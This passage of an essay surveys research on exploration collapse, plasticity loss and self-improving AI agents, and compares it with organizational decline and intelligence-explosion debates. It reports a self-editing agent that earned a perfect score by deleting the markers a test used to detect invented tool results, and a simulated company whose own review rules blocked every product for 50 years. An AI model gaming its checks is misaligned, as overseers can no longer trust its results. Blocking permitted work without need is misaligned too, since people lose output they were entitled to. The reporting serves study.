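Trainers can try to restore exploration when it declines. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web, using search and other tools up to 75 times per task. The agent's entropy fell sharply before its performance reached its limit, and it began to repeat a few research methods. When entropy kept falling and rewards stopped rising, the researchers returned to an earlier version of the agent and resumed training with a bonus for higher entropy and a lower learning rate.

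Performance then improved further. But the last test also allowed the agent more tool use than earlier tests did, so the improvement may not be due to the intervention alone. Tai and colleagues chose not to reward entropy from the start because the agent already explored a lot early in training and needed to use what it had found.

Narrowing is especially dangerous when there is no answer key. Some methods reward the answer the model gives most often, on the assumption that the majority is usually right. If nine of 16 answers to a problem are 12 and seven are 15, training pushes the model toward 12 even if 15 is correct. Once all its answers agree, the model has nothing left to learn from, much like March's organization after its members' beliefs converge.

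Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large a bonus for rare answers must be to prevent this. Suppose 15 of 16 answers agree. Each of the 15 gets a reward of 1, and all 16 get a bonus of c × ln(1/share), where share is the fraction of the 16 that match the answer. Each majority answer then gets 1 + c ln(16/15), while the lone answer gets only the bonus, c ln 16. The lone answer gets more only if c exceeds 1/ln 15, or about 0.37. With G answers per problem, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1), which matches their result for a bonus added before GRPO rescales the rewards. A bonus added after the rescaling must be two to three times larger.

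In their test on mathematics problems, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but it lowered pass@1. Such a bonus can keep a correct answer available, but it favors a rare wrong answer just as much, so the model still needs another way to identify the right one.

### Loss of plasticity

A model with low entropy may still learn quickly if someone shows it a better method. A neural network that loses plasticity, by contrast, becomes worse at learning new things even when it receives the right answers.

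Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. In one setting, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent early in the series to 77 percent by the 2,000th task, about the level of a much simpler linear network. The tasks were not getting harder, and a fresh network could still learn them well.

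During the decline, many of the network's units, the small elements that respond to features of the input, stopped responding to anything. Others began to respond in similar ways, and the weights grew larger, which can make further adjustment difficult.

Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with a method called continual backpropagation. It estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's output and regularly resets a very small fraction of the least useful ones. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, so it can start to detect something new. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so the reset does not immediately disturb what the network already does. Reset units are exempt from another reset until they have had time to become useful.

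Later work suggests that there are alternatives to resetting units, and that some can work better. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Clare Lyle and colleagues found several independent causes, so a fix for one could leave the others in place. They got good results by combining layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, with weight decay, which keeps its weights small. In 2025, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared resetting whole units with resetting individual weights. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalization, and about equally well otherwise.

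These experiments mostly used networks far smaller than a modern language model, and the networks learned long series of changing tasks. They show that a network can lose its ability to learn, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning causes this loss in language models. Lin's failed restart from step 150 is not conclusive either, because a model that seldom succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. A better test would give the collapsed model and an untrained copy the same correct solutions to a new kind of task, then compare how fast they learn.

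## AI agents that keep a record and rewrite their own code

An AI agent can also improve without any change to its language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes training, which changes the model's weights, from changes to the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control program around the model. Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo than training. If the weights never change, training cannot narrow the model, but the agent can still settle on whatever worked first.

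### Agents that learn from their own notes

In a method called Reflexion, an agent attempts a task, writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently, and reads its notes before the next attempt. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a Reflexion agent with one that had no memory, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash for both. Each agent made 20 attempts at a 25-room maze, with ten steps per attempt. The Reflexion agent settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the room worth 80. The agent without memory wandered more and sometimes reached that room.

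Li and colleagues call this exploration collapse, and note that a good average score can hide it. Suppose an agent without memory scores 80 in one attempt out of ten and 20 in the rest. Its average is 26, well below 40, but it has an 88 percent chance of finding the better room at least once in 20 attempts.

Li and colleagues also had both agents play three text adventure games 50 times each. In most cases the Reflexion agent had the higher average and the lower maximum, like the reliable firm in March's model of competition. The notes were still useful, since in a larger test on nine games the Reflexion agent had the higher average over the last five attempts in every game.

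The hot stove effect begins with a bad experience, but the Reflexion agent never entered the room worth 80, so it had no bad experience there. Its notes described what it had done, so they didn't list what it hadn't tried.

### A map of untried options

Li and colleagues' remedy, APEX, gives the agent such a list. It keeps a map of milestones, such as picking up a lantern, and records which ones the agent must reach before others become possible. The agent uses the map in four steps:

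1. It chooses a milestone that is currently within reach, starting with any it has never tried.
2. After every few attempts at the game, it corrects the map using what happened.
3. It updates each milestone's average reward. A milestone also gets credit for what it makes possible, so a key that earns no points gains value from the treasure room it opens.
4. It looks through its records for actions that were available but that it never took, and adds them to the map as new milestones.

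The agent chooses among milestones it has already tried by drawing a random number for each and picking the highest. Each number comes from a normal distribution centred on that milestone's average reward, with a standard deviation of √(variance/visits). Suppose one milestone has averaged 8 over 50 visits and a second has averaged 6 over two visits, both with a variance of 16. The agent picks the second about 24 percent of the time. If the second still averages 6 after 50 visits, the agent picks it less than 1 percent of the time. The agent will therefore often retry a milestone after a few poor results, but rarely after many.

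The table gives average scores over the last five of 50 attempts at three games.

| Game | No memory | Reflexion | APEX without step 4 | Full APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 65.0 | 73.0 |
| Pentari | 6.0 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| Ztuu | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 29.0 |

APEX had the highest score on all nine games. On Ztuu, the map was no better than ordinary notes until the agent started adding untried options to it. When the agent instead usually chose the milestone with the best average and occasionally picked one at random, it scored only 1.0 on Ztuu and 48.0 on Zork1.

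APEX also did best in all five categories of a test with 812 tasks on realistic websites, beating the next best method by 1.3 to 14.4 percentage points. Reflexion did worse than an agent with no memory in three of the five categories, so an agent's notes can sometimes lower even its average performance. APEX has limits too, since it can add only options that its past attempts have revealed.

### Branching from an archive of earlier versions

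Some agents go further and rewrite their own programs. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing.

The system starts with a single programming agent, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working versions so far. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

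High-scoring versions are more likely to become parents. Each new descendant lowers a version's chance of being picked again, but every version always has some chance.

A program that keeps only its current best version can get stuck on a local peak, as the furniture maker in the NK example did. With an archive, the furniture maker could have kept the worse chain-store design and reached the higher peak from there. A real firm would have to operate with the worse design in the meantime, but a software agent can test a weak version without deploying it.

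After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. According to a summary on the Hugging Face page *Darwin Godel Machine*, one version of the agent that scored 40.5 percent on SWE-bench descended from a version that scored 23.3 percent.

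According to the same summary, the system reached only 23.0 percent on SWE-bench without the archive. But in that comparison the system always built on its latest version, good or bad, so a single harmful edit could hold back every later version. The comparison does not test the more sensible rule of keeping the best version found so far.

An archive also doesn't protect against a misleading measure. In a separate experiment, the system had to reduce how often an agent invented tool results. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect the problem.

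### Present score and capacity to improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring versions as parents, on the assumption that a better programmer will also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each version's score with the best score among its descendants.

They also proposed another guide, which judges a version by its whole family, meaning the version itself and all its descendants:

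family score = tests passed by the family / tests taken by the family

In the invented example below, a search based on each version's own score would favor A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B.

| Version | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 40% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 60% |

The next table shows how closely each guide correlated with the best score among a version's descendants. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests. SICA is another self-editing agent that chooses versions by their scores.

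| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA's score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Family score | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

In the weighted results, a version's own score accounts for 8 to 20 percent of the variation in its descendants' best result, while the family score accounts for 61 percent on SWE-bench and 39 percent on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch with the best descendant from each family score, so that the score would not include the result it was meant to predict. The family score's advantage is less certain on SWE-bench than on Polyglot, because on SWE-bench it nearly disappears without the weighting.

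This result is the closest measured counterpart to a firm that performs well now but improves badly later. It does not show that success itself harms later improvement, because all the correlations are positive, meaning that high scorers tended to have better descendants. A version's position in the search also affects the correlation. The first version scored only 40 percent on SWE-bench, yet every later version descended from it, including the best. Early versions will often combine low scores with excellent descendants simply because they came first, which weakens the correlation even if they were no easier to improve than later ones.

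The search uses the family score to decide which version to modify. It draws a random number for each version, as APEX does for milestones, so families with few tests still get chances. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. A separate rule decides when to create a new version instead of testing the existing ones further. It creates one whenever

N<sup>0.6</sup> ≥ number of versions

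where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, puts each new version through a series of tests at once, even if it keeps failing.

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. In each test, one version of the agent attempted one task. Each benchmark had about 60 tasks.

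| Method | SWE-bench accuracy | Polyglot accuracy | CPU-hours, SWE-bench | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | Did not finish | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine was the most accurate on both benchmarks, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by about two tasks on each. The reduction in computing time was much larger. Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to letting each processor start a new job as soon as it finishes the last, so the reduction is weak evidence for the value of the family score.

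The table also tests the archive better than the comparison with no archive does. Zhang and colleagues describe SICA as hill-climbing, yet it came within about two tasks of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and one on Polyglot, even though errors stopped its SWE-bench run less than halfway through its budget.

A longer run provides stronger evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine makes agents better at programming in general. After 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, accuracy had risen from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, accuracy rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent.

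### When the improvement procedure can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agent, but people wrote the procedure that tells the agent what to improve. Self-improvement works for programming because an agent that programs better can make better edits to its own code. An agent that gets better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at making those edits.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements into one program and let the agent edit both. They tested it on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks not used in the search.

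| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent's scores of 0.0 on paper decisions exaggerate the gain. It failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning that format. The hyperagent's lead over the hand-customized system was not statistically significant.

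The robot task gives a clearer example of escaping a local peak. During the search, the agents designed rewards that taught the robot to walk. In the final test, they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The hand-customized system often produced agents whose robots only stood tall, while robots trained by the hyperagent's agents almost always learned to jump.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the hyperagents had learned anything general about making improvements. They used improvement procedures that had developed on the first two tasks, without further changes, to improve an agent that graded mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the grading score had risen by 0.620, compared with a median gain of zero with the original procedure.

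The new procedures included tools for tracking results and keeping notes. One agent noted that its latest version accepted 94 percent of papers and that accuracy had fallen from 61 to 52 percent. It concluded that an earlier change had gone too far and planned a correction. These tools play a role similar to NUMMI's routines for changing other routines.

Starting with the transferred improvement procedures sped up early progress, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a better final result. After 200 rounds in which agents could keep editing their procedures, those that began with the transferred versions reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. In these experiments, people still determined how the system chose parents and scored new versions.

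### Comparing failures across tasks and families

Another way to improve the procedure is to give it better evidence. In the systems descended from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent usually edits its code after studying one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. The designers, not the agents, chose these kinds of comparison.

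Suppose one failed task requires skills 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another requires skills 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each failure alone has four possible causes. If both failures have the same cause, it must be skill 4. The inference fails if the causes differ, but it usually gives the agent fewer skills to check.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same model and 200 tests for each. On about 60 SWE-bench tasks, accuracy rose from 68.3 percent to 78.3 percent with their method and to 73.3 percent with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The difference was larger on Polyglot, where accuracy rose from 50.8 percent to 93.2 percent with their method and to 77.9 percent with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Without comparisons between branches, their method reached only 74.6 percent on Polyglot.

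The agents developed on Polyglot also performed differently on other programming tests. On a sample of tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent solved 16.7 percent and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent solved 26.7 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved only 13.3 percent, which shows that improvement on one benchmark can fail to carry over to another. The searches were expensive, so Liu and colleagues could repeat them only a limited number of times, and some of the difference between the methods may be due to chance.

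The value of learning from other branches fits Fang and colleagues' simulations of semi-isolated groups.

### A search that narrowed and widened again

Designers can also instruct agents to keep trying different things. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 machine learning experiments that two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The agents were looking for the best way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. They could combine video-processing models, training settings and other choices in 108,000 ways, not counting settings that varied continuously.

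Li used entropy to measure how varied the agents' choices were. It fell from about 2.8 after 400 experiments to about 0.8 after 800, as the agents concentrated on one video model, V-JEPA 2. By about 1,800 experiments it had risen to 3.8. If Li used natural logarithms, these values correspond to choosing evenly among about 16, two and 45 combinations.

Li credits the recovery partly to diversity budgets, instructions in the agents' prompts that periodically made them explore again. This is plausible, but the second agent seems to have become active after about 1,500 proposals and to have made a different pattern of choices, which alone could have raised the entropy. Running the same agents without diversity budgets would help separate the two explanations.

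It is also unclear how much the renewed exploration helped. The 100 best results all used V-JEPA 2, the model the agents had already settled on. Much of the measured progress came from people fixing errors in the software, which more varied experiments could not have corrected. The agents had been learning from unreliable scores because 8,730 experiments used a contaminated test set and, for part of the time, the software silently ignored some of the settings the agents chose.

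### Simulated firms that see a change coming

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) used language models to simulate a technology company from 1990 to 2040. In each of nine periods, the model wrote strategy memos for three departments, criticized them as an internal "Red Team", and then decided as the board what the company should build. For the six periods from 1990 to 2026, a judge compared each decision with what actually happened. The judge also wrote lessons that the company used in later periods.

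Ghosh ran the simulation four times, which gave 24 judged periods. In all 24, the judge scored the company higher for recognizing the coming technology than for choosing which part of the market to build in, by an average of 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. In the first run, for example, the company identified hypertext, the basis of the web, in a 1990 memo, but the board chose to build an email gateway. In 1996 the company considered ranking search results by what people clicked on, but it kept the idea as a research project and cancelled it in 1998. The boards tended to choose products close to what the company already had, much as Polaroid preferred digital cameras that would still use its film.

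In one run, the Red Team set numerical targets that every project had to meet before the company would build any software. The company ran small manual trials for 50 years and never released a product. It still received the highest average score for the historical periods, because the scoring rewarded caution and did not directly penalize missed opportunities. Its stored lessons were all about how to test ideas, and it changed its business in only three of eight transitions. The other three companies, which mostly stored lessons about markets and customers, changed theirs at every transition.

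This is weak evidence about how AI organizations would behave. In each run, the same model played the company and judged it, and it already knew which technologies had succeeded. The later runs probably had access to records of the first, so they were not independent. Ghosh also wrote one of the board's decisions during a service outage. Even an unbiased company might show the same gap, because its departments could suggest six strategies in each period while the board had to choose one. Ghosh proposes repeating the test with invented technological histories, which no model could remember, and with a judge from a different model family.

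## Which causes of decline carry over to AI systems

A cause of decline carries over to AI only if the AI system has the features that allowed the cause to take effect in a firm. Ghosh's simulated companies behaved a little like Polaroid, but an AI system and a firm can show the same symptom for different reasons.

| Case | What declined | Main cause | What reversed or limited the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
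| March's simulated organization | Ability to correct shared beliefs | Members came to agree | New members or random guesses |
| Firm on a rugged landscape | Ability to find a better design | Interdependent decisions | Changing several decisions at once |
| Ford | Ability to change its product cheaply | Specialized machines and a confident founder | A long shutdown and a new model |
| Hard disk makers | Speed in adopting smaller drives | Existing sales and existing customers | Fear that a rival would move first |
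| Polaroid | Search for new ways to earn money | Managers' beliefs about film and prints | Nothing in time |
| Google | Its lead in chatbots | Caution about reputation, cost and advertising | Competition from ChatGPT |
| Long-stable nations | Economic growth | Possibly interest groups | War or political reform |
| Ageing firms | Influence of their patents | Refinement of their own earlier work | New firms, for the economy as a whole |
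| Language models in training | Range of problems solved or solutions found | Rewards for answers they already favored | Harder problems and outside solutions |
| Agents that keep notes | Search for untried options | Notes only on what they had done | A list of what they had not tried |

In AI laboratories, people and models now build the next model together. Some causes of decline can affect the models, while others affect only the company developing them. Either kind could slow the laboratory's progress.

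### Learning from results, and parts that depend on one another

Any system that uses past results to decide what to try next can end up neglecting options it has seldom tried. This applies to reinforcement learning models as much as to managers with budgets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. It lists loss of diversity among the typical failures, along with loops in which a system keeps confirming its own mistakes.

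They also observe that self-improvement has worked best where a reliable check exists. Checks range from a formal proof checker, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest. A proof checker largely removes the hot stove effect, because it never rejects a correct proof through bad luck. But it cannot show how good an unfamiliar method would become with practice, so a competency trap is still possible.

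Suppose a laboratory's current model design scores 60 in a small test and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in computing. A new design scores 54 but gains 8 points each time, so it draws level after a hundredfold increase and leads by 3 points after a thousandfold increase. A second test with ten times the computing would show the gap shrinking from 6 points to 3. A laboratory can run that second test far more easily than Ford could have tried out a new factory, so the trap should be weaker for AI, though a laboratory that stopped after the first test would still keep the old design.

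Interdependence also carries over. Developers adjust a model's design, data, training method and software to suit one another, so changing one alone can make the whole system worse. AI can try combinations much faster than a firm can, but the number of combinations grows faster still. Thirty yes-or-no choices give about a billion designs, and a million tests would cover only about 0.1 percent of them.

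### Sales, equipment and divided interests

A model has no sales to protect, so the replacement effect can influence only its owner. The effect probably matters least for progress that would drive an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory that builds a better AI researcher for its own use doesn't take customers from its own products. But the laboratory may still give chips and engineers to a product that already makes money, as IBM's divisions did before headquarters intervened.

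AI chips and established model designs partly resemble Ford's machines. The chips are very good at the calculations that present models need, and years of software and experience support the same designs. A design that needed different calculations would run poorly at first, even if it had more potential. But programmers can run many kinds of network on the same chips, so the chips are closer to Chevrolet's general-purpose machine tools than to Ford's mill for 15 engine blocks.

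A single model working toward one goal has no divided interests, but a large team of agents might. Suppose 100 agents share a laboratory's computers, and each earns rewards only for its own project. Like Olson's interest groups, each agent would gain by taking computing time from the others. Also giving each agent a small share of the laboratory's total gain would do little to change this incentive.

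Rewarding every agent for the total result would remove this conflict but make learning harder, because an agent cannot easily tell whether its own work helped raise the total. Firms face a similar problem with bonuses. Designers have more control over what their agents are rewarded for than a firm has over its managers' ambitions, but the people in the laboratory still have departments and careers of their own.

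### What AI can do that firms cannot

AI developers can copy a successful system exactly. General Motors took years to spread NUMMI's methods to its other plants, whereas a laboratory can run thousands of copies of its best agent as soon as it has the computers. But exact copies start out in complete agreement, and March's simulated organization stopped learning once its members reached that point.

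Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote among 101 copies would be right only about 2 percent of the time. More copies make the result more consistent without making it more accurate. To gain variety, a laboratory has to give the copies different information, training or methods.

Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model by reloading its saved weights, whereas Ford could not quickly restore the general-purpose machines and skilled workers it had replaced. This helps only if someone notices the decline and knows which version was better.

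If a model's true success rate fell from 60 to 57 percent, the worse version would still score at least as well as the better one about a third of the time on a test of 100 tasks, but almost never on a test of 10,000. Even the larger test would miss a decline in an ability it did not measure. Restoring an earlier version may also bring back lost flexibility but leave the system with less information about present conditions, because the world has changed since that version was made.

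A third advantage is that AI systems can easily try many variants and keep the weak ones in an archive. If all the designs are unrelated, a search that tries 1,000 of them finds a new best design about 7.5 times on average, counting the first, and a search that tries a million does so about 14 times. A thousand times as many trials therefore gives only about twice as many improvements. Running many trials helps much more when a system can learn from the failures, as the agents that compared failures across tasks did.

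Developers can train a new network from random weights while keeping their data and code. The new network starts without any loss of plasticity the old one had, and the process resembles a new firm replacing an old one it has learned from. But if the new network learns mostly from the old one's answers, it may inherit the same narrow habits.

AI systems can also measure their own loss of variety, for example through policy entropy or pass@k. Few firms have anything comparable. Developers can use these measures to detect when a model has stopped using methods it once used, but not to find methods that no version has ever tried. A model can also raise its entropy just by rewording the same idea. Chen, Wang and Qu separate checking answers from the earlier step of choosing what is worth checking, and better tests help mainly with the checking.

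### The argument from organizations

Some writers have used organizations to question whether AI would ever undergo an intelligence explosion. Their argument has three steps:

1. According to the usual case for an explosion, a capable system can improve its own abilities, and each improvement makes the next one easier.
2. Organizations are capable systems too. They do many things that no individual can, and they spend money on better staff, methods and computers. A software company may even use its own product to write the next version.
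3. No organization has undergone an intelligence explosion, so the usual case must leave something out.

People have compared corporations to AI for years. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are artificial agents already living among us, and considered a takeover by intelligent robots very unlikely. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has noted that one argument about AI also seems to apply to human groups such as corporations. The more careful version of the comparison leaves open whether AI could improve explosively, but requires anyone who expects this to explain why AI would do so when organizations did not.

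The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar question in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that used its own tools to build better tools, until it outgrew the rest of the economy. The closest real example he discussed was Douglas Engelbart's research group, which built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build more of them. The group invented the computer mouse but never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

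The main reply is that a company can reorganize its staff but cannot change how their brains work. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, published on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped create, makes this point and adds that hiring more people does not make them think faster. An AI system might improve its own algorithms and think faster by running on faster computers.

Arbital also argues that people's abilities combine well for some tasks and badly for others. Boeing's engineers can design a far better airliner together than any of them could alone. But if Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player play alone. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from around the world who voted on each move. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* also says that corporations are superintelligent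 only in a limited, collective sense.

This reply gives a good reason to expect AI to improve in ways that firms cannot. It is less relevant to the causes of narrowing, because a system that can rewrite itself can still keep making the same kind of change. Arbital also assumes that copies of an AI would cooperate perfectly, but copies with the same weights might not if each has its own task and rewards.

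### How much the difference matters

A standard model of research makes the reply more precise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth in A per unit of time = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive they are. If λ is less than 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. If β is greater than 0, ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

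When a firm improves its methods, its staff does not automatically grow, so L stays the same. But if AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses its computers, then research labor L equals computing power C times A, because a more efficient program lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. Replacing L with CA changes the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β.

The next table shows how long each doubling of A takes compared with the one before, if λ is 0.5 and the number of chips is fixed.

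| How fast ideas become harder to find | Fixed human staff | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (β = 0.3) | 23% longer | 13% shorter |
| Quickly (β = 0.7) | 62% longer | 15% longer |

Progress speeds up from one doubling to the next only if λ is greater than β. A firm with a fixed staff always slows down when ideas get harder to find, but AI might not. We cannot tell from the record of individual firms whether it would, because that record includes no cases in which better methods multiplied the number of researchers.

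Human groups have improved at an accelerating rate when their success increased the number of minds at work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population and economic growth rates had risen over the last million years, roughly in line with the size of the population. Better technology supported more people, who produced more ideas.

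In the accelerating case in the table, if the first doubling took a year, A would become infinite in less than eight years. That is impossible, so something must slow the process before then. One limit is the generation time, the time one loop of improvement takes. If a loop cannot take less than a fixed time, such as a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can never become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

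In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough. He notes that in one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. He argues that claims of such unusual growth need strong evidence, and that research tends to yield less as the easy discoveries run out. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

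Thorstad's evidence comes from whole fields and industries, so it avoids some problems with arguing from individual firms. The argument does not depend on bad management or divided interests. If good ideas are rarer, even a perfectly run AI laboratory would find it harder to come up with them.

### Stalling, and stalling below a dangerous level

It is much easier to defend the claim that AI improvement will eventually stall than the claim that it will stall before AI becomes dangerous, though skeptics often move from the first to the second. Every physical process has limits, and even people who use models with infinite growth expect those models to fail at some point. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI capabilities could grow by many orders of magnitude before leveling off.

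Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows that progress can transform the world even as ideas become much harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Chipmakers kept up the pace by increasing their research effort by about 7 percent a year. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies hardware capacity roughly three millionfold.

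Thorstad fairly replies that three million times more hardware does not mean three million times more intelligence. He also compares AI with world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the 20th century. In a model published in 1960, population became infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a reason not to extend a curve forever, but 11 billion is still about seven times the population of 1900.

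Thorstad reasonably demands strong evidence for an explosion that makes AI thousands of times more intelligent than people, because it would require long and rapid growth. But an AI might become dangerous with much less growth, for example if it were somewhat better than experts at one task, such as breaking into computers, and could run as thousands of copies.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI might stall because models become good at what they can practice, and most skills require feedback from the real world. An AI that improved itself inside a data center would learn to score well on its own tests but would have no way to measure whether it was getting better at running a company or winning an election. Reed notes that on one programming test, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Managers who follow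 a misleading measure have the same problem, and Reed compares a model's need for outside feedback with a firm's need for profit.

His argument is strongest for tasks that depend on what customers or voters want. Laboratory science has a related limit. According to a summary of *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report, digital workers can copy themselves without loss but must still wait for chemical reactions and other physical experiments. Both limits matter less in some fields. A computer can check a proof or test a program in seconds, and an agent that tries to break into a computer system quickly finds out whether it succeeded. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached real systems during testing in several cases, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Progress could therefore stall in business strategy and still be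 fast in a dangerous field.

### The pace of AI research in 2026

Recent results in mathematics count against the idea that AI has already stalled. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within about six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of its results than of human ones. But mathematical results can be checked unusually reliably, so they are a weaker guide to fields where checking is difficult.

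Evidence from AI research itself is more relevant to the question. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well 20 models could design experiments and interpret the results. They gave each model eight research problems and had a separate coding agent run its experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. They recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. They counted a model as twice as efficient if it reached the same score using half as much computing for its experiments.

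Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, and the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that AI has not stalled at choosing experiments. The effect on a laboratory's overall progress would be smaller. If experiments take half the time needed to produce a new model, and everything else takes as long as before, running the experiments 2.3 times as fast would make the whole process about 1.4 times as fast, and even instant experiments would only double its speed.

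TasteVal also starts from a fixed problem, so it does not test whether a model can choose a good problem. Anthropic studied part of that skill with a benchmark called TASTE, which has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models predict which proposal experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent at its highest effort, while guessing would give 50 percent.

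The low score suggests that models are worse at choosing research topics than at designing experiments. But a model with better judgment than the researchers would also disagree with them. If developers trained models to match researchers' current preferences, the models' judgments might become both more convincing and more conventional.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of Google DeepMind's research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research from start to finish. According to the news site Decrypt, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate.

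In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim the process could run on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

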